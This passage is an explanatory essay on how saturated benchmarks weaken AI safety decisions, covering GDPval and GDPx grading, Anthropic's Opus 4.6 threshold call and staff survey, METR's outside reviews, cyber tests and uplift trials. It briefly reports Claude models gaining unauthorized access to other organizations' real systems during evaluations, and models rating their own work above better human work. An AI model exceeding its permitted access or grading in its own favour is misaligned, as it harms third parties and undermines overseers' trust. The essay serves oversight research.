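Expert grading also takes a lot of professional time. A GDPval comparison takes more than an hour on average, so grading the 220 public tasks once takes more than 220 hours per model, or more than 660 with three graders. An automatic grader can grade the same tasks overnight whenever a new model comes out.

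### What realism costs in repeatability

OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval to reduce the cost of grading. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That doesn't make it a safe replacement for them, because human errors partly cancel out across graders, but a single model will repeat its own biases on every task. Hong found that models ranked their own output above better human work, a bias that would inflate models' scores under an automatic grader.

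Realistic tests can also rank the same models differently. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. The firm's *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing sectors by their share of GDP, and argues that a test of frontier models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the reverse of their order on Epoch's tasks.

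Most of this conflict may be noise. If we treat the GDPx scores as pass rates, each has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a gap of 2.9 points isn't significant. Safety filters also lowered both models' scores in some fields. But the choice of work matters too, because neither benchmark measures judgement in general. Epoch tests research, writing and design at one small organization, and a model that suits Epoch may not suit a law firm.

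Human grading also makes progress harder to track, because the graders and their standards can change. An automatic grader gives the same file the same score every year, as long as nobody changes the code. Human graders move on to other jobs, and those who stay may come to expect more as they see better work. A report that looked impressive in 2025 could look ordinary in 2027, so a model's score could stall while its work improved. Organizers could detect this by mixing some old deliverables, unlabelled, into each new round. If the old work scored 10 points lower than before, the standard would have risen, and they could adjust the new scores to match. This would add to the cost of grading, but without it, organizers can't distinguish slower progress from stricter grading.

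## What happens to safety decisions when models pass the hardest test?

AI developers use some benchmarks to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. They pick a dangerous ability, such as automating AI research, and test the model on tasks that should be easier. If the model fails, they conclude that it also lacks the dangerous ability and needs only lighter safeguards.

This works because failing a test sets an upper limit on a model's ability. For example, a model that can't speed up a small program won't be able to run a research lab. Once a model passes, it may be able to do slightly more than the test requires or vastly more, and the test can't show which.

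Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass the test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 20% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 0.7%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 35%. Now suppose models improve until even those without the dangerous ability pass 95% of the time. The chance then stays at 10% whether the new model passes or fails, so the test no longer gives the developer evidence of either danger or safety.

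Even a failed test shows the limit of a model's abilities only if the model was trying and had good tools and enough attempts. Developers therefore test for dangerous abilities under more favorable conditions than they would use for a leaderboard. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company counted the best score from any version of the model saved during training, including versions without safety training. In most of its AI research tests, it reported the best of 30 runs.

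### The Claude Opus 4.6 decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds. When the company released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the next threshold for AI research was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. For a model above that threshold, the policy required a certain level of security and a written case explaining the risks from any misaligned goals and how Anthropic had reduced them.

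Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out this ability. The tasks included speeding up low-level code, training a language model, writing a compiler and carrying out small research projects. Opus 4.6 reached most of the pass marks, and Anthropic concluded that most of these tests could no longer help show that a model was below the threshold.

On the code-speed task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup, above the pass mark of 300, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. It did this in an experimental scaffold that more than doubled its performance in the standard one, so its standard result must have been below 214. If Anthropic had used only the standard scaffold, it would have recorded a failure, which would have seemed reassuring. An upper limit measured in one scaffold may not hold in a better one.

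Because its tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding and tools. The staff said the model struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work and to weigh the organization's priorities. But they estimated that it had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%.

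Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold, though it described itself as in "a gray zone" with an unclear margin. As a precaution, it wrote the risk report that a model above the threshold would have needed. The required security was already in place, so an error in the survey would have changed little in practice.

The survey mattered more for the company's overall risk assessment, where the same 16 answers were the main evidence. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" and called Opus 4.6 "far from" able to fully automate the work needed for research in key fields. This doesn't strictly contradict the gray zone, because automating a whole field is harder than doing one junior job.

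### What 16 answers could show

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The most serious was that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 staff had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been zero out of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

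Five of the 16 had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". A more accurate summary would be 11 initial answers of "unlikely", four more after a follow-up, and one missing. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but following up only on the worrying answers could still bias the result.

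METR also doubted that staff can judge this well. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

It also objected to the threshold. If AI systems ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. Showing that an AI system can't completely replace a researcher doesn't rule out such a speedup.

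METR (2026) said in its review summary that it would likely have disagreed with the "very low" rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests (which put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours) and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Months of uneventful public use are good evidence, but Anthropic didn't have them when it had to decide whether to release the model.

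### Cyber tests ran out too

Opus 4.6 also solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each. On CyberGym, another security benchmark, it scored 66% with one attempt. Anthropic called all its cyber tests saturated and said the tests could no longer track progress. Only Cybench clearly fits the definition used earlier, since a score of 66% seems to leave room for improvement. But Anthropic's internal testing had also shown signs of hacking ability that neither benchmark captured.

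Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber ability, so these scores didn't trigger new safeguards. The company said it would prioritize harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

By July, the problem had spread well beyond one company. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents from the security firm Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin has an interest in saying this because it sells AI-based security testing, but the claim fits Anthropic's experience. US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, though keeping a test private protects only against memorization.

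Testing a model for dangerous cyber abilities can itself be dangerous. Evaluators switch off the released version's safeguards to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, so a containment mistake is much more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents.

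### Faulty tests can mislead in either direction

OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete 75% of a set of tasks.

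| Grader's fault | Tasks really completed | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects 20% of correct work | 90% | 72% | Safeguards too light |
| Accepts 20% of wrong work | 70% | 76% | Safeguards heavier than needed |

On a leaderboard, accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work are about equally bad. For a safety decision, rejecting correct work is usually worse, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Benchmark builders who worry about inflated scores tend to make their tests stricter, so a benchmark designed for leaderboards may understate a model's abilities when a developer uses it to rule out danger.

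### Longer tasks and trials with people

The most direct remedy is to build tasks that models still fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit. It said it would need more hard tasks to establish one by testing alone.

METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it had focused on the wrong measures of success. METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. This is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but a much weaker one than a set of easier tasks that the model can't do.

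New tasks would restore the limit for a while, but timing them is slow. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, and stronger models might arrive before they finished. A developer could skip the timing and ask experts whether each task is easier than the dangerous ability, but this would bring back some of the subjectivity the test was supposed to avoid.

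Another option is an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people. In one of Anthropic's trials, 20 biologists with PhDs wrote plans for new laboratory methods, some with a model and some with only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. A trial like this resembles actual misuse more closely than an automated benchmark does, because it includes people using the model.

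These trials are slow and small, and their conditions can vary. In another set of trials, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the critical failures that would stop the protocol from working.

| Model assisting the group | Time allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
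| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The groups with more time made fewer critical errors, so these figures can't show whether Opus 4.6 was really less helpful than the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged that the time limits may explain some of the difference.

Anthropic also changed what counts as a warning sign, from fewer than 4.5 failures to fewer than 1.8. It said the new figure better reflects the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. All three groups were above both limits, so the change didn't affect this decision. But a future group that averaged three failures would no longer count as a warning sign.

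### How an outside evaluator weighed the evidence

Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning when no test gives a clear answer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

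The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

Their agreement therefore depended on an upper limit on ability, but METR's hardest software tasks had not established one for Mythos 5 in June. Software skill isn't the only ability that matters, since a misaligned model might also have to hide its actions. Still, if limited ability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, that reason will weaken with each new generation of models.

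Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk from automated research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic still rated this risk low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already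 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't fully check that judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw the redacted evidence but still couldn't settle the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

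Some critics doubt that METR can be an effective check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, much as supervisors do in some banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that its reviews are more than a formality, but it can't make Anthropic act on them.

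A more independent reviewer would still lack good methods for assessing safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Reviewers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

### Benchmarks written into regulation

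Regulators face the same problem, and they usually move more slowly than developers. Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation often can't be updated as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. METR's January 2026 task suite was nearly saturated by February, so a rule that named it could have been out of date before it took effect.

They consider saturation most harmful when a benchmark is also known to be flawed, because officials may then believe a question about a model's abilities is settled when it isn't. They recommend that developers report not only the best score but also statistical uncertainty and how tightly the top scores are bunched. They also hope for a public index that tracks saturation as it happens.

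Akhtar and Reuel cite Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which defines when general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, as an example of benchmarks affecting regulation. The article refers to benchmarks without naming any and lets the European Commission update the criteria, so it is less exposed to saturation than a fixed list of benchmarks would be.

A rule could name the dangerous ability instead of the test. The developer would then have to show that its chosen test can still distinguish models that have the ability from those that don't. This would keep the rule current, but it would also let developers choose convenient tests, so an independent reviewer would need to check their choices.
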